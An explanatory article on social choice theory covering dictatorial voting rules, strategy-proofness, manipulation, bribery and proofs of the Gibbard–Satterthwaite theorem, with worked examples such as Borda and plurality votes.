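# Dictatorial mechanisms and strategy-proofness in social choice

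## Voting rules, truthful reports and dictators

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, a dictatorial mechanism is a procedure that lets one person, fixed in advance, determine the outcome. Theorists study it because participants can never gain by lying about their preferences, as they sometimes can under familiar voting methods. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, dictatorship is the only voting method with this property when at least three outcomes are possible, voters may hold any preferences, and chance plays no part. Many researchers have since looked for ways around this result, such as drawing the dictator by lot, letting people choose in turn, or considering only problems in which some preferences never occur.

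### The vocabulary

In the standard model, a group must choose exactly one of several alternatives, such as candidates for a post, sites for a bridge or tax rates. Each voter has a strict ranking, which orders the alternatives from best to worst without ties. A voter with the ranking abc likes a best and c least. Three alternatives allow six such rankings, and four allow 24. A profile lists every voter's ranking, and a rule is a function that assigns an outcome to every profile. A rule is also called a social choice function or a direct mechanism.

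Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, the founding result of the modern field, concerns a more demanding kind of rule that turns a profile into a complete collective ranking. As Demuynck points out in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026), a group that needs only a winner does not need the rest of the ranking.

A rule in this sense is simply a mapping from inputs to outputs. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, contrasts it with a rule in the everyday sense, a set of instructions that people could extend to new cases. Two counting methods that yield the same outcome at every profile are therefore the same rule, even if their procedures differ. Bonanno, in *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, counts the possible rules for two voters and three alternatives. There are 36 profiles and three possible outcomes at each, which makes 3³⁶ rules, more than 150,000 trillion. Nobody can inspect that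 many one by one, so theorists state conditions and ask which rules meet them.

The domain of a voting rule is the set of rankings that voters are allowed to have. It is unrestricted if it includes every ranking. The range is the set of alternatives that the rule selects for at least one profile. It can be smaller than the set of alternatives on the ballot, because the rule may never select some of them.

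A rule is unanimous if it selects an alternative whenever every voter ranks it first. In Bonanno's example, this determines the outcome for only 12 of the 36 profiles and still leaves about 282 billion rules. Pareto efficiency is a stronger condition. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. A rule that always selects efficient outcomes must be unanimous, because everyone prefers a shared favourite to any other alternative. But a unanimous rule can select inefficient outcomes. Suppose a rule for three voters selects their common favourite if they have one and d otherwise. If their rankings are abcd, bacd and cabd, the rule selects d, although all three voters prefer a.

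A voting rule is anonymous if its outcome stays the same when voters exchange their reports, so the outcome depends only on how many voters submit each ranking.

### A vote that rewards a false ballot

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, is unanimous and efficient. It is also anonymous if it breaks ties without regard to who cast which ballot. With four candidates, it gives three points for each first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last. Suppose Alice's true ranking is abcd, while Bob's and Carol's are both cbda. The table shows the points from Alice, Bob and Carol, in that order, for two ballots Alice might cast.

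| Candidate | Alice reports abcd, the truth | Alice reports badc |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| b | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| c | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 |
| d | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

If Alice votes truthfully, c beats b by seven points to six. If she moves b to the top of her ballot and c to the bottom, b gains a point and c loses one, so b wins by seven points to six. She truly prefers b to c, so she does better by voting falsely. She cannot make her favourite, a, win, because given Bob's and Carol's ballots, a can get at most three points and c gets at least six.

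A rule is manipulable if at some profile some voter gains by reporting a false ranking, and strategy-proof if that never happens. Let f be the rule, ≻ᵢ voter i's true ranking, ≻′ᵢ any other ranking that i might report, and ≻₋ᵢ the reports of everyone else. Then f is strategy-proof if, for all i, ≻ᵢ, ≻′ᵢ and ≻₋ᵢ, voter i does not prefer f(≻′ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) to f(≻ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) according to ≻ᵢ. Reporting truthfully must therefore be a best reply to whatever the others report, whether or not their reports are honest.

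A rule is manipulable if one voter can gain by lying at one profile, so knowing that a rule is manipulable tells us little about how often voters can exploit it, or which of them can. Bonanno illustrates this with three voters and three alternatives. A first place from Voter 1 is worth 1.5 points, a first place from either of the others is worth one, and the alternative with the most points wins. Voter 1 never gains by lying. If the other two agree, their shared choice wins with at least two points whatever Voter 1 reports. If they disagree, Voter 1's reported favourite wins, so Voter 1 does best by reporting the true one. Voter 2, however, can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose Voter 1 reports cba, Voter 3 reports abc, and Voter 2's true ranking is bac. If Voter 2 reports honestly, c wins with 1.5 points. If Voter 2 puts a first instead, a wins with two points, and Voter 2 prefers a to c.

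### Who counts as a dictator

A dictator is a voter, fixed in advance, whose favourite alternative in the range the rule selects at every profile. The range is the set of alternatives that the rule selects at some profile. If a dictator likes d best but the rule never selects d, it selects the dictator's favourite among the alternatives in the range.

In a dictatorship, the same voter must get his or her way at every profile, so List describes the dictator as an "antecedently fixed individual". Plurality voting, in which the alternative with the most first places wins, doesn't meet this condition. The winner is always somebody's favourite, but that voter can differ from one profile to another. A rule with at least two alternatives in its range and an unrestricted domain can have only one dictator, because two dictators with different favourites could not both get their way. A dictatorship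 among several voters cannot be anonymous, because the outcome changes if the dictator exchanges reports with someone who has a different favourite.

In everyday speech, people confuse this notion with several others. Alice is pivotal in the Borda example, which means that her report can change the outcome given what Bob and Carol have reported. Bob is also pivotal, because b would have beaten c if he had reported badc instead of his true ranking. Carol could have changed the outcome too, so all three voters are pivotal at the same profile, but none of them is a dictator. Voter 1 in Bonanno's weighted vote prevails whenever the other two disagree, but is only a privileged voter, since the other two can combine to win. That rule treats the voters unequally but has no dictator, which shows that anonymity and the absence of a dictator are different requirements.

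Suppose two partners keep their present arrangement, a, unless both prefer a new one, b. Each has a veto, the power to block b, but neither can impose b alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes similar procedures for collective rankings, called "liberum veto oligarchies". The group ranks x above y if every member of the oligarchy does, and never does so if any member strictly prefers y to x. A dictatorship is the special case of an oligarchy with one member, who can both block and impose.

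Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, doubts that history offers any dictator in Arrow's sense, someone whose every strict preference becomes the society's preference, and remarks that even Hitler and Stalin did not qualify. He finds it easier to imagine such men as what he calls partial dictators, after the philosopher Michael Dummett's work, meaning people who can impose their preference on at least one pair of alternatives. Someone with no title can also be a dictator in the formal sense. For example, the treasurer is the dictator of a committee whose chair always announces whatever the treasurer ranks first.

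A dictator is hardest to distinguish from a voter who merely agrees with the outcome. A committee member may be on the winning side in ten votes out of ten because the others share the same tastes, and that record fits majority rule as well as it fits dictatorship. To tell the two apart, one has to know what would have happened under profiles that never arose, in which the member's preferences differed from everyone else's. The economist Aanund Hylland made this point about analyses confined to a single profile, where a "dictator" is anyone whose preferences match the collective ones. As he wrote, "Nothing is necessarily wrong with that".

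Requiring agreement at every profile closes this gap only if the profiles are varied enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority, so the collective preference matches Zelig's at every profile that can occur. He therefore satisfies Arrow's definition of a dictator, even though he is plainly a follower. An unrestricted domain removes this problem because it includes profiles at which a voter disagrees with everyone else, and luck or agreeable neighbours alone cannot explain why someone prevails at those profiles too.

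Defining dictatorship over all profiles, before anyone votes, also makes practical sense because people choose a rule before they know which preferences they will have to reconcile. Arrow argued for an unrestricted domain on this ground. If the designers assume nothing about the voters' preferences, the rule must work for all of them. An objection to dictatorship is therefore an objection to the rule itself, and it stands even if the rule produces a popular choice the first time it is used.

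### The appeal of strategy-proofness and its limits

Alice's lie worked because she knew how the others would vote. If Bob had expected it, he could have reported cdab, moving b from second place to last. With Alice's false ballot and Carol's honest one, c would then win again, by six points to five. Alice and Bob must therefore each guess what the other will report, and an error by either could produce a result that neither wants. A strategy-proof rule makes this guessing unnecessary. Reporting the truth is then what game theorists call a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good for each voter as any other report, whatever the others do. Voters therefore lose nothing by being poorly informed about their neighbours or bad at calculation.

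Truthful reports also give better information. After Alice's manipulation, her ballot ranks b first and c last, although she likes a best and d least. Anyone who used the ballots to judge how well the result served the voters, or to plan the next decision, would start from false data. If every voter has good reason to be honest, and acts on it, an organiser can take the reports at face value. Borda defended his method by relying on the voters' character. He replied to critics, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!", according to lecture slides by the computer scientist Nisarg Shah.

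Strategy-proofness is nevertheless a modest guarantee. Shah's slides list a constant rule, which always selects the same alternative, alongside dictatorship as an easy way to satisfy it. Nobody can gain by lying under a constant rule because it ignores the ballots, but every voter may detest the outcome. Strategy-proofness does not require efficiency or fairness. It prevents a voter from gaining by lying alone, but two voters may still gain by coordinating their reports. A truthful report is never worse for a voter than a lie, but it is not always better, so a voter whose report makes no difference has no incentive to be careful with it. Participants may also fail to notice or believe that a rule is strategy-proof.

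Failing the condition is not always a disaster. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, notes that people under a manipulable rule are not always able to manipulate it; they only lack a guarantee that nobody can. They may still vote honestly because they don't know how others will vote, or out of integrity. How reassuring this is depends on the setting, since a small committee whose members know each other's views looks much more like Alice's situation than a national election does.

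### From conjecture to theorem

Scholars suspected that every reasonable voting method rewards some lies before anyone proved it. In 1960 the economist William Vickrey conjectured that any voting rule immune to manipulation must satisfy certain of Arrow's conditions. A year later Dummett and Robin Farquharson, in an article on stability in voting, wrote that it "seems unlikely" that any voting procedure never makes it advantageous to vote insincerely. According to Salles, this was a passing remark in the first pages of an article about something else, and Vlek adds that they proved a similar result only for majority games, a limited class of procedures. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard confirmed their conjecture for all significant voting systems without chance, through a broader theorem about procedures in which people may act in any way, not only by submitting rankings.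 Satterthwaite reached the result independently in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin the same year, and also issued a discussion paper, *The Existence of a Strategy Proof Voting Procedure* (1973). By the time his article appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1975, as Eichinger recounts in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* (2009), he had read Gibbard's proof, and the article also developed the link with Arrow's conditions that Vickrey had suspected.

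## Why nobody gains by lying when one person decides

A dictator who tells the truth gets the best outcome the rule can produce, and nobody else can change the outcome. That is nearly the whole proof that dictatorship is strategy-proof. The full proof uses the idea of a menu, which also shows where other rules fail and which changes to a dictatorship would make lying worthwhile.

### Menus

A voter's menu is the set of outcomes that the voter can bring about by changing his or her own report while the others' reports stay the same. In the Borda example, Alice's menu consists of b and c, because none of her ballots can make a or d win. Her menu might be different if Bob or Carol voted differently. Nothing on her own ballot can alter it, because it already takes account of every ballot she could cast. In symbols, if the others report ≻₋ᵢ, voter i's menu is

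Mᵢ(≻₋ᵢ) = { f(≻ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) : ≻ᵢ is any ranking that i may report }.

In *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies* (1979), Peter Hammond used this idea to show that a rule is strategy-proof if and only if every participant who reports truthfully always receives the best item on his or her menu. He restates the result in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* (1998), where each person chooses from a budget set that does not depend on his or her own characteristics. For example, a shopper who faces posted prices has no reason to disguise her tastes, because they don't affect what she can afford. Voting theorists often call menus option sets, as Barberà does when stating the same result in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*.

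*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) gives a short proof that nobody gains by lying when one person decides. The proof is for procedures that match people to institutions, but the same reasoning works for voting.

Suppose first that a rule is strategy-proof, and let x be any item on voter i's menu, so some report by i produces x. If i preferred x to the result of an honest report, i would gain by submitting the report that produces x, which strategy-proofness rules out. The honest result is therefore at least as good for i as anything else on the menu.

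Suppose that an honest report always gets each voter the best item on the menu. A false report gets the voter an item from the same menu, so it cannot get them a better one. No voter can gain by lying, so the rule is strategy-proof.

A rule is therefore strategy-proof if, for each voter, there is a set of outcomes that the voter's own report cannot affect and from which the rule always selects the voter's reported favourite. As Gonczarowski and colleagues note, any such set must be the voter's menu. On an unrestricted domain, the voter can obtain any outcome in the set by ranking it first, and can never obtain one outside it.

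*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) describes majority voting between Yes and No with an odd number of voters. A voter's menu contains both options if the voter is decisive and only one if not. A decisive voter gets the preferred option by voting honestly, and any other voter cannot change the outcome. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, even though the size of each voter's menu depends on the others' votes.

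### The menus under a dictatorship

Suppose Dora is the dictator, Ann and Ben are the other voters, and the domain is unrestricted. The rule selects the alternative in its range that Dora ranks highest. She can therefore obtain any alternative in the range by ranking it first, so her menu is the whole range, whatever Ann and Ben report. An honest report gets her the alternative she most prefers on that menu.

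Given Dora's report, the rule selects her favourite whatever Ben reports, so his menu contains only that alternative. He may dislike it, but honesty still gets him the best item on his menu. The same is true of Ann. All three voters therefore satisfy Hammond's condition, and the rule is strategy-proof. Basteck and Lojkine, who use menus to measure freedom and power, likewise describe a dictatorship as a rule under which one person can choose among all the possible outcomes and everyone else's menu always has a single item.

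Checking every lie would take much longer. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 6³ = 216 profiles. At each profile, each voter could submit any of five false rankings, so there are 216 × 3 × 5 = 3,240 possible misreports. With four alternatives, there are 953,856. Using menus shortens the work for any rule. With three alternatives, each voter faces only 36 combinations of the others' reports, so there are 108 menus to examine. Under Dora's dictatorship, her 36 menus are all identical, and the other 72 have one item each.

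### A vote that fails the test

Plurality voting fails Hammond's condition. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each vote for one of three alternatives, and ties go to the alternative that comes first alphabetically. Ann votes for a, Ben votes for b, and Cat truly prefers c to b and b to a.

| Cat votes for | Votes for a, b, c | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1, 0 | a |
| b | 1, 2, 0 | b |
| c, the truth | 1, 1, 1 | a |

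Cat's menu consists of a and b. She prefers b, but her truthful vote produces a, so she gains by voting for b. The rule uses only her top-ranked alternative, which she cannot get, so her preference for b over a has no effect unless she pretends that b is her favourite.

Under this rule, 96 of the 3,240 possible misreports benefit the voter who makes them. In each case, the three voters have different favourites, so that *a* wins the tie, and a voter who ranks *a* last switches to his or her second choice. Someone who tried twenty misreports at random would probably find none that helped, so a few examples in which lying fails cannot establish that a rule is strategy-proof.

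Changing the rule to remove Cat's reason to lie can give another voter a reason to lie. Suppose b now wins whenever Ann puts a first, Ben puts b first and Cat reports cba. Cat no longer has a reason to lie in that situation, but Ann does if her true ranking is acb. An honest vote gives her b, her last choice, but if she votes for c, c wins with two votes. This can happen because changing the outcome at one profile also changes other voters' menus. A dictatorship avoids this problem because only one voter ever has a menu with more than one item.

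### Hard cases

Under some rules, the one person who decides can still gain by lying. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, calls a procedure unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the result, and calls that voter the ruler. For example, a unilateral rule might select whatever the ruler ranks last. A ruler whose true ranking is abc can obtain any of the three alternatives, but an honest ballot produces c, while reporting cba produces a. The ruler can obtain his or her favourite every time under this rule, but only by submitting a false ballot.

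The rule also violates a condition that Gibbard calls nonperversity, which requires that moving an alternative up a ranking never makes it less likely to win. If the ruler moves c up from last place, c stops winning. In the same article, Gibbard proves that a unilateral rule that does not use chance is strategy-proof only if its ruler is a dictator over the possible outcomes. For each possible outcome, the ruler has a report that always produces it, because the rule ignores all other ballots. If an honest report did not produce the ruler's favorite possible outcome, the ruler could gain by submitting the report that does.

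A dictatorship remains strategy-proof when some alternatives on the ballot can never win, provided the rule selects the dictator's highest-ranked alternative among those that can. Suppose Dora's ranking is dabc and the rule never selects d. If it selects a, she can't do better by lying, because a is the best item on her menu. But suppose the rule uses only her first choice and selects c by default if that choice can't win. If Dora honestly puts d first, she gets c, her last choice. Like Cat under plurality voting, she does better by lying, in this case by putting a first.

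A constant rule meets Hammond's condition because every voter's menu has one item. Every voter also counts as a dictator, although none has any influence, because the only alternative in the range is everyone's favourite in the range and the rule selects it at every profile. The definition identifies a person with power only if the rule has at least two possible outcomes.

Ties in preferences cause a more serious problem. The standard model excludes them by requiring strict rankings, but people are often indifferent. Suppose Dora, the dictator, likes a, b and c equally and better than anything else, and the rule lets Ann, Ben and Cat choose among them by plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Ann votes for a, Ben votes for b, and Cat prefers c to b and b to a. If Cat votes for c, the three-way tie goes to a, so she does better by voting for b. The rule is therefore manipulable, even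 though Dora always gets one of her favourites and has no reason to lie.

Gibbard argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a voting procedure with ties is manipulable without considering how it breaks them. When one person decides, breaking ties with a fixed list would be safe, because the list doesn't depend on anyone's report. Letting a second person, whom Gibbard calls the "prime henchman", choose among the tied options would also be safe.

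### Reports that do not matter

A voter with a single item on the menu does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Ben can report his true ranking, reverse it or fill in the ballot at random, and the outcome will be the same.

The same is true of most of Dora's ballot. The rule uses only the alternative in the range that she ranks highest, so if her true ranking is abc, she loses nothing by reporting acb. With three voters and three alternatives, any of which can win, 2,376 of the 3,240 possible misreports leave the outcome unchanged. The other 864 are all Dora's, and each gets her something worse than her favourite. These are the only cases in which anyone has a positive reason to be truthful. If a lottery chose the dictator after the vote, every voter would have such a reason, since any ballot might be the one that counts.

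This takes away much of the practical value of truthful voting, because an organiser could not rely on what Ann and Ben report. They might well be honest, since they lose nothing by it, but the rule gives them no reason to be. The organiser could stop collecting their ballots without affecting the decision. Strategy-proofness is easy to satisfy under a dictatorship because the rule ignores most of what voters report.

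Ann and Ben may also have reason to lie outside the vote. Suppose the alternatives are sites for a bridge, and Ben, who knows the ground, prefers site b. He can falsely tell Dora that site a floods every winter. If she believes him, she will honestly rank b first. Strategy-proofness doesn't rule this out, because it takes Dora's preferences as given and concerns only what people report to the rule.

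### Coalitions

Groups cannot gain by lying under a dictatorship either, provided that nobody can pay anyone else. Barberà defines a group manipulation as a joint misreport that leaves every member of the group strictly better off. A group without Dora cannot change the outcome, and a group that includes her cannot make her strictly better off, because she already gets her favourite in the range.

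With strict rankings, the result still holds if a manipulation need only benefit some members and harm none, because any change in the outcome would make Dora worse off. But it can fail if she is indifferent between a and b. If the rule would otherwise select a, she can rank b first, which helps Ben and leaves her no worse off.

On an unrestricted domain, resistance to manipulation by groups does not set dictatorship apart from other strategy-proof voting rules. Root and Ahn (2020) point out in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* that if everyone must share the same outcome, a strategy-proof rule is automatically proof against groups too. This can fail on a smaller domain. In one of Barberà's examples, a club with two voters, two candidates and a quota of one admits every candidate whom at least one member supports. Each member judges each candidate separately,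 and no member can gain by lying alone. Suppose Ann wants only the first candidate and Ben only the second, but both would rather admit nobody than admit both. If they vote honestly, both candidates get in, but both members would be better off if they agreed to support nobody.

### Bribes and threats

Payments can change which alternative the dictator ranks first. Suppose a is worth 10 to Dora and b is worth 8, while Ben would gain 5 if b won instead of a. He offers her 3 to rank b first. She gives up 2 and receives 3, for a net gain of 1, while Ben gains 5 and pays 3, for a net gain of 2. Dora still chooses from the same alternatives, but b now comes with money. Similarly, if Ben credibly threatens to do her 3 units' worth of harm unless b wins, she will prefer b to a with the harm, and will rank b first. In both cases she chooses the best option available to her, so the argument for strategy-proofness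 still holds for her new preferences, but the outcome may not match the preferences she had before Ben approached her.

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, defines a condition that prevents such deals when a rule chooses both an outcome and payments among the participants. A rule is bribe-proof if nobody can gain by lying alone and nobody can pay another person to misreport in a way that leaves both of them better off. The bribe cancels out when the two people's gains are added, so a profitable deal exists exactly when a misreport increases their combined payoff. In the example, switching from a to b lowers Dora's payoff by 2 and raises Ben's by 5, which leaves 3 for them to share.

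The condition is extremely demanding. Schummer shows that if the number of outcomes is finite and people's valuations can vary continuously, no one's payoff under a bribe-proof rule can depend on anyone else's report. Suppose Dora is almost indifferent between a and b, so a tiny payment is enough to change her report. If Ben is noticeably better off under b, he will gladly pay her, so a bribe-proof rule must leave him equally well off in both cases. If the domain of valuations is also rich enough, only constant rules are bribe-proof. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, reached the same conclusion under weaker conditions.

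This result depends on the number of outcomes being finite. Suppose the group is choosing a point on a line, and everyone loses one unit for each unit of distance between the chosen point and their own ideal. Dora's ideal is 1.4. If she can choose any point, moving away from 1.4 loses her at least as much as anyone else gains, so no deal with any one person can make them both better off. If only whole numbers are available, she chooses 1, which is 0.4 from her ideal, and would lose only 0.2 by switching to 2. If Ben's ideal is 3, he gains one unit from the switch, so any payment from him to Dora between 0.2 and 1 makes them both better off. Schummer makes the same observation about a rule that selects the median of the voters' favourite points.

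Schummer says his results describe a worst case because they assume that the two people trust each other completely. Ben must believe that Dora will vote as agreed, and Dora must believe that he will pay. But the results still hold if only some fraction of the bribe arrives. Hammond draws a similar contrast for economies where people can trade goods on the side, in which it is generally much harder to protect a mechanism against coalitions that do so than against individual lies.

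Bribery does not necessarily lead to a worse decision. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied situations in which several parties with conflicting interests offer rewards or bribes to one person who makes a decision. The decision is efficient in the equilibria they call truthful, where the offers correctly reflect how much each party prefers one alternative to another. In Dora's case, Ben's bribe moves the decision from a to b, which raises the total if nobody else objects. But the result then depends on what people can and will pay, and someone who cares a great deal but has no money cannot make an offer.

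*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows that a committee can be cheaper to bribe than a dictator, even though the briber has more people to persuade. In its example, a developer wants to buy a green space from three neighbours, who decide by majority vote. At the price offered, each neighbour would lose an amount θ from the sale. The developer promises each of them slightly more than θ for voting yes together with exactly one other neighbour, and nothing otherwise.

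If the other two neighbours vote the same way, a neighbour's vote changes nothing and earns nothing. If they disagree, a yes vote decides the matter, and the bribe more than covers the neighbour's loss. Voting yes is never worse than voting no and is sometimes better, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer gets the land without paying any bribes.

A single neighbour with the power to decide would refuse any bribe smaller than θ. The developer would have to pay at least that much, although the other two neighbours would still suffer uncompensated losses. According to the published version, *Bribing Voters* (2007), a key condition for taking over the committee for free is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from others. Dal Bó also finds that voters can limit the outsider's influence through binding agreements among themselves, but that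 unenforceable agreements do not help.

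## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: why truthfulness forces a dictator

Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, since no voter can gain by lying, and it treats voters equally. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes that when at least three alternatives can win and voters may hold any ranking, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. Its proofs show how ruling out profitable lies one by one leaves a single voter with all the influence.

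### The theorem and its variants

When a finite number of voters may each submit any strict ranking of the alternatives, a deterministic rule whose range contains at least three alternatives is strategy-proof only if it has a dictator. The converse also holds, because a dictatorship over strict rankings is always strategy-proof.

When voters may be indifferent between alternatives, a strategy-proof rule must still have a dictator, who always gets one of his or her favourites, but a rule with a dictator may be manipulable. The rule in the earlier example was manipulable because Ann, Ben and Cat voted by plurality on the alternatives that Dora, the dictator, liked equally.

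Many statements of the theorem replace the assumption about the range with another. *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Baryshnikov and Root, 2023) requires that each alternative win at some profile. *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (Arunava Sen, 2001) requires that the rule be unanimous. Both require at least three alternatives. For strategy-proof rules, the two assumptions are equivalent. A unanimous rule can select every alternative, because an alternative wins when everyone ranks it first. Conversely, suppose a strategy-proof rule selects x at some profile, and the voters switch one at a time to any rankings with x at the top. If x stopped winning when Ann switched, then Ann would gain by reporting her old ranking when the new one was her true ranking. So x wins whenever everyone ranks it first.

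Under a strategy-proof rule, the way voters rank alternatives that can never win does not affect the outcome. An honest report gets a voter the best item on his or her menu, and menus contain only alternatives in the range. An organiser could therefore delete the other alternatives from the ballot without changing any result. Even so, the version of the theorem that requires at least three alternatives in the range covers more rules than the version that requires unanimity. If a committee lists four sites for a bridge but can never choose the fourth, its rule is not unanimous, but the theorem still applies because the other three sites can win.

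### Procedures that do not use rankings

People often vote without submitting a ranking; they may instead grade candidates, approve several or vote in rounds. Gibbard covered such procedures by proving his theorem for game forms. A game form is a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of players' strategies. A strategy is any complete plan of action open to a player.

As Vlek explains, a game form doesn't specify which strategy would be honest for a person with given preferences, so the question of manipulation doesn't arise. Gibbard asked instead whether a game form is straightforward, meaning that every player has a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. A dictator is a player who has, for each possible outcome, a strategy that produces it whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

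Approval voting, for example, is not straightforward. Each voter approves any number of alternatives, and the one with the most approvals wins. Suppose ties go to the alternative that comes first alphabetically, and Cat prefers c to b and b to a. If Ann approves only b and Ben only c, Cat should approve c but not b, since approving both would create a tie that b wins. If Ann approves only a and Ben only b, Cat has to approve b, because otherwise a wins. No ballot is best in both situations, so Cat has to guess what the others will do.

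The theorem about voting rules follows directly, because a voting rule is a game form whose strategies are rankings, and a strategy-proof rule is a straightforward game form. The theorem about game forms can also be derived from the one about voting rules. If each player in a straightforward game form gives a ranking to an assistant, who plays a dominant strategy for that ranking, the players face an ordinary voting rule. This rule is strategy-proof because the assistants already do as well as possible for a player who reports honestly.

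The players can also use strategies that no assistant would choose, so we must still show that a dictator for the voting rule is a dictator for the game form. Suppose some combination of strategies produces y. If every player likes y best, they can switch one at a time to their assistants' choices without changing the outcome, because a dominant strategy does at least as well as any other and each player already has their favourite. The voting rule can therefore produce every outcome that the game form can, and if there are at least three, it has a dictator, Dora. Now suppose Dora uses the strategy her assistant chooses when she ranks x first, but the other players' strategies produce a different outcome, y. If the others all liked y best, they could switch to their assistants' choices and y would still result. The voting rule would then select y although Dora ranked x first, which is impossible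 because she is its dictator.

A game form with a dictator need not be straightforward. Suppose the chair of a committee may either name the winner or leave the decision to a Borda count among the other members. The chair can bring about any outcome, and so is a dictator in Gibbard's sense. But if the chair leaves the decision to the other members, they have the usual reasons to misreport their preferences.

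### Two voters

Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, introduced a direct proof based on menus, and they recommend it for the classroom. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only voters, and their rule is strategy-proof with at least three alternatives in its range. The proof examines Ben's menu given Ann's report. By Hammond's condition, the rule always selects Ben's favourite item from this menu. From here on, "favourite" means a voter's favourite in the range.

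Ann's favourite, x, is always on Ben's menu. Since x is in the range, it wins at some profile. If Ben submits his ballot from that profile and Ann reports honestly, x must win again, or she would gain by submitting her own ballot from that profile. So Ben has a ballot that produces x. For example, suppose a wins when Ann reports bca and Ben reports cab. If Ann's true ranking is abc and Ben again reports cab, a must win, because otherwise she would gain by reporting bca. If Ann and Ben share a favourite, it therefore wins, because it is on Ben's menu and he likes it best.

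Ben's menu depends only on which alternative Ann ranks first. Suppose instead that two of her rankings both put x first, but z is on Ben's menu only when she reports the first ranking. If Ben ranks z first and x second, Ann's first ranking produces z and her second produces x. If the first is her true ranking, she gains by reporting the second. For example, suppose Ben can choose between a and c when Ann reports abc, but can obtain only a when she reports acb. If Ben's ranking is cab and Ann's is abc, an honest report gives her c, her last choice, while reporting acb gives her a.

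That menu contains either Ann's favourite alone or the whole range. Suppose it contains her favourite x and another alternative y, but not z. Let Ann rank x first and z second, and let Ben rank z first and y second. Ben can't have z, so honest reports produce y. But if Ann falsely puts z first, z wins because both reports rank it first, and she prefers z to y. For example, suppose Ben's menu is a and b whenever Ann puts a first. If Ann's ranking is acb and Ben's is cba, honest reports produce b, Ann's last choice. She can get c, her second choice, by reporting cab.

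Either Ben's menu contains only Ann's favourite, whatever that favourite is, or it always contains the whole range. Suppose instead that his menu contains only x when Ann puts x first, but the whole range when she puts y first. Let Ann rank y first, x second and z third, and let Ben rank z first. If both report honestly, the outcome is z, because Ben can choose anything in the range. If Ann falsely puts x first, the outcome is x, which she prefers to z, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.

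Two possibilities remain. If Ben's menu always contains only Ann's favourite, her favourite always wins and she is the dictator. If his menu is always the whole range, his favourite always wins and he is the dictator.

With three alternatives, Ann has six possible rankings, and each can be assigned any of the seven non-empty sets of alternatives as Ben's menu. There are therefore 7⁶ ways to assign menus to Ben, and each yields exactly one rule under which he never gains by lying.

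| Condition, added to those above it | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 3³⁶ |
| Ben never gains by lying | 7⁶ = 117,649 |
| Ann's favourite is always on Ben's menu | 4⁶ = 4,096 |
| Ben's menu depends only on Ann's favourite | 4³ = 64 |
| Each menu has one item or all three | 2³ = 8 |
| The same case holds for every favourite | 2 |

Requiring that Ben have no reason to lie eliminates nearly all the rules, but more than a hundred thousand remain. The rest of the proof uses only Ann's incentives.

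The last step of the proof fails when only two alternatives can win. In the earlier example, two partners keep their present arrangement, a, unless both prefer b. If Ann puts a first, Ben can obtain only a, and if she puts b first, he can obtain either. Ben's menus are of different kinds, but Ann cannot exploit this. With three alternatives, lying helped her because it replaced her third choice with her second. Here, if she prefers b and Ben votes for a, she gets a whether or not she lies.

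All the lies in this proof involve the top two places in some voter's ranking. Sen pointed out that the argument therefore doesn't require every ranking to be possible, which matters for rules defined on smaller sets of rankings.

### More voters

Sen extends the result to any number of voters by treating two of them as one. Suppose the theorem holds for every smaller number of voters, from two upwards, and take a unanimous, strategy-proof rule for Ann, Ben, Cat and possibly others. Requiring Ann and Ben to submit identical ballots gives a rule with one fewer voter, in which a "joint voter" replaces them.

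The smaller rule is unanimous because the original one is. It is also strategy-proof. Suppose the joint voter replaces a true ranking with a false one, with Ann and Ben making the switch one after the other. Neither switch can lead to an outcome that is better according to the true ranking, or the person making it could have gained by lying under the original rule. The joint voter therefore cannot gain from the two switches together. Since the smaller rule is unanimous and strategy-proof, it has a dictator.

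If the dictator is someone other than the joint voter, say Cat, then she is also the dictator of the original rule. Let a be Cat's favourite, and suppose b wins when Ann and Ben report different rankings. If Ann copied Ben's ballot, a would win, so if her own ballot is honest, she must rank b at least as high as a. If Ben copied Ann's ballot instead, a would also win. If Ben's true ranking were the same as Ann's, he could then make b win by switching back to his original ballot, so that shared ranking must place a at least as high as b. Because rankings are strict, a and b must be the same alternative.

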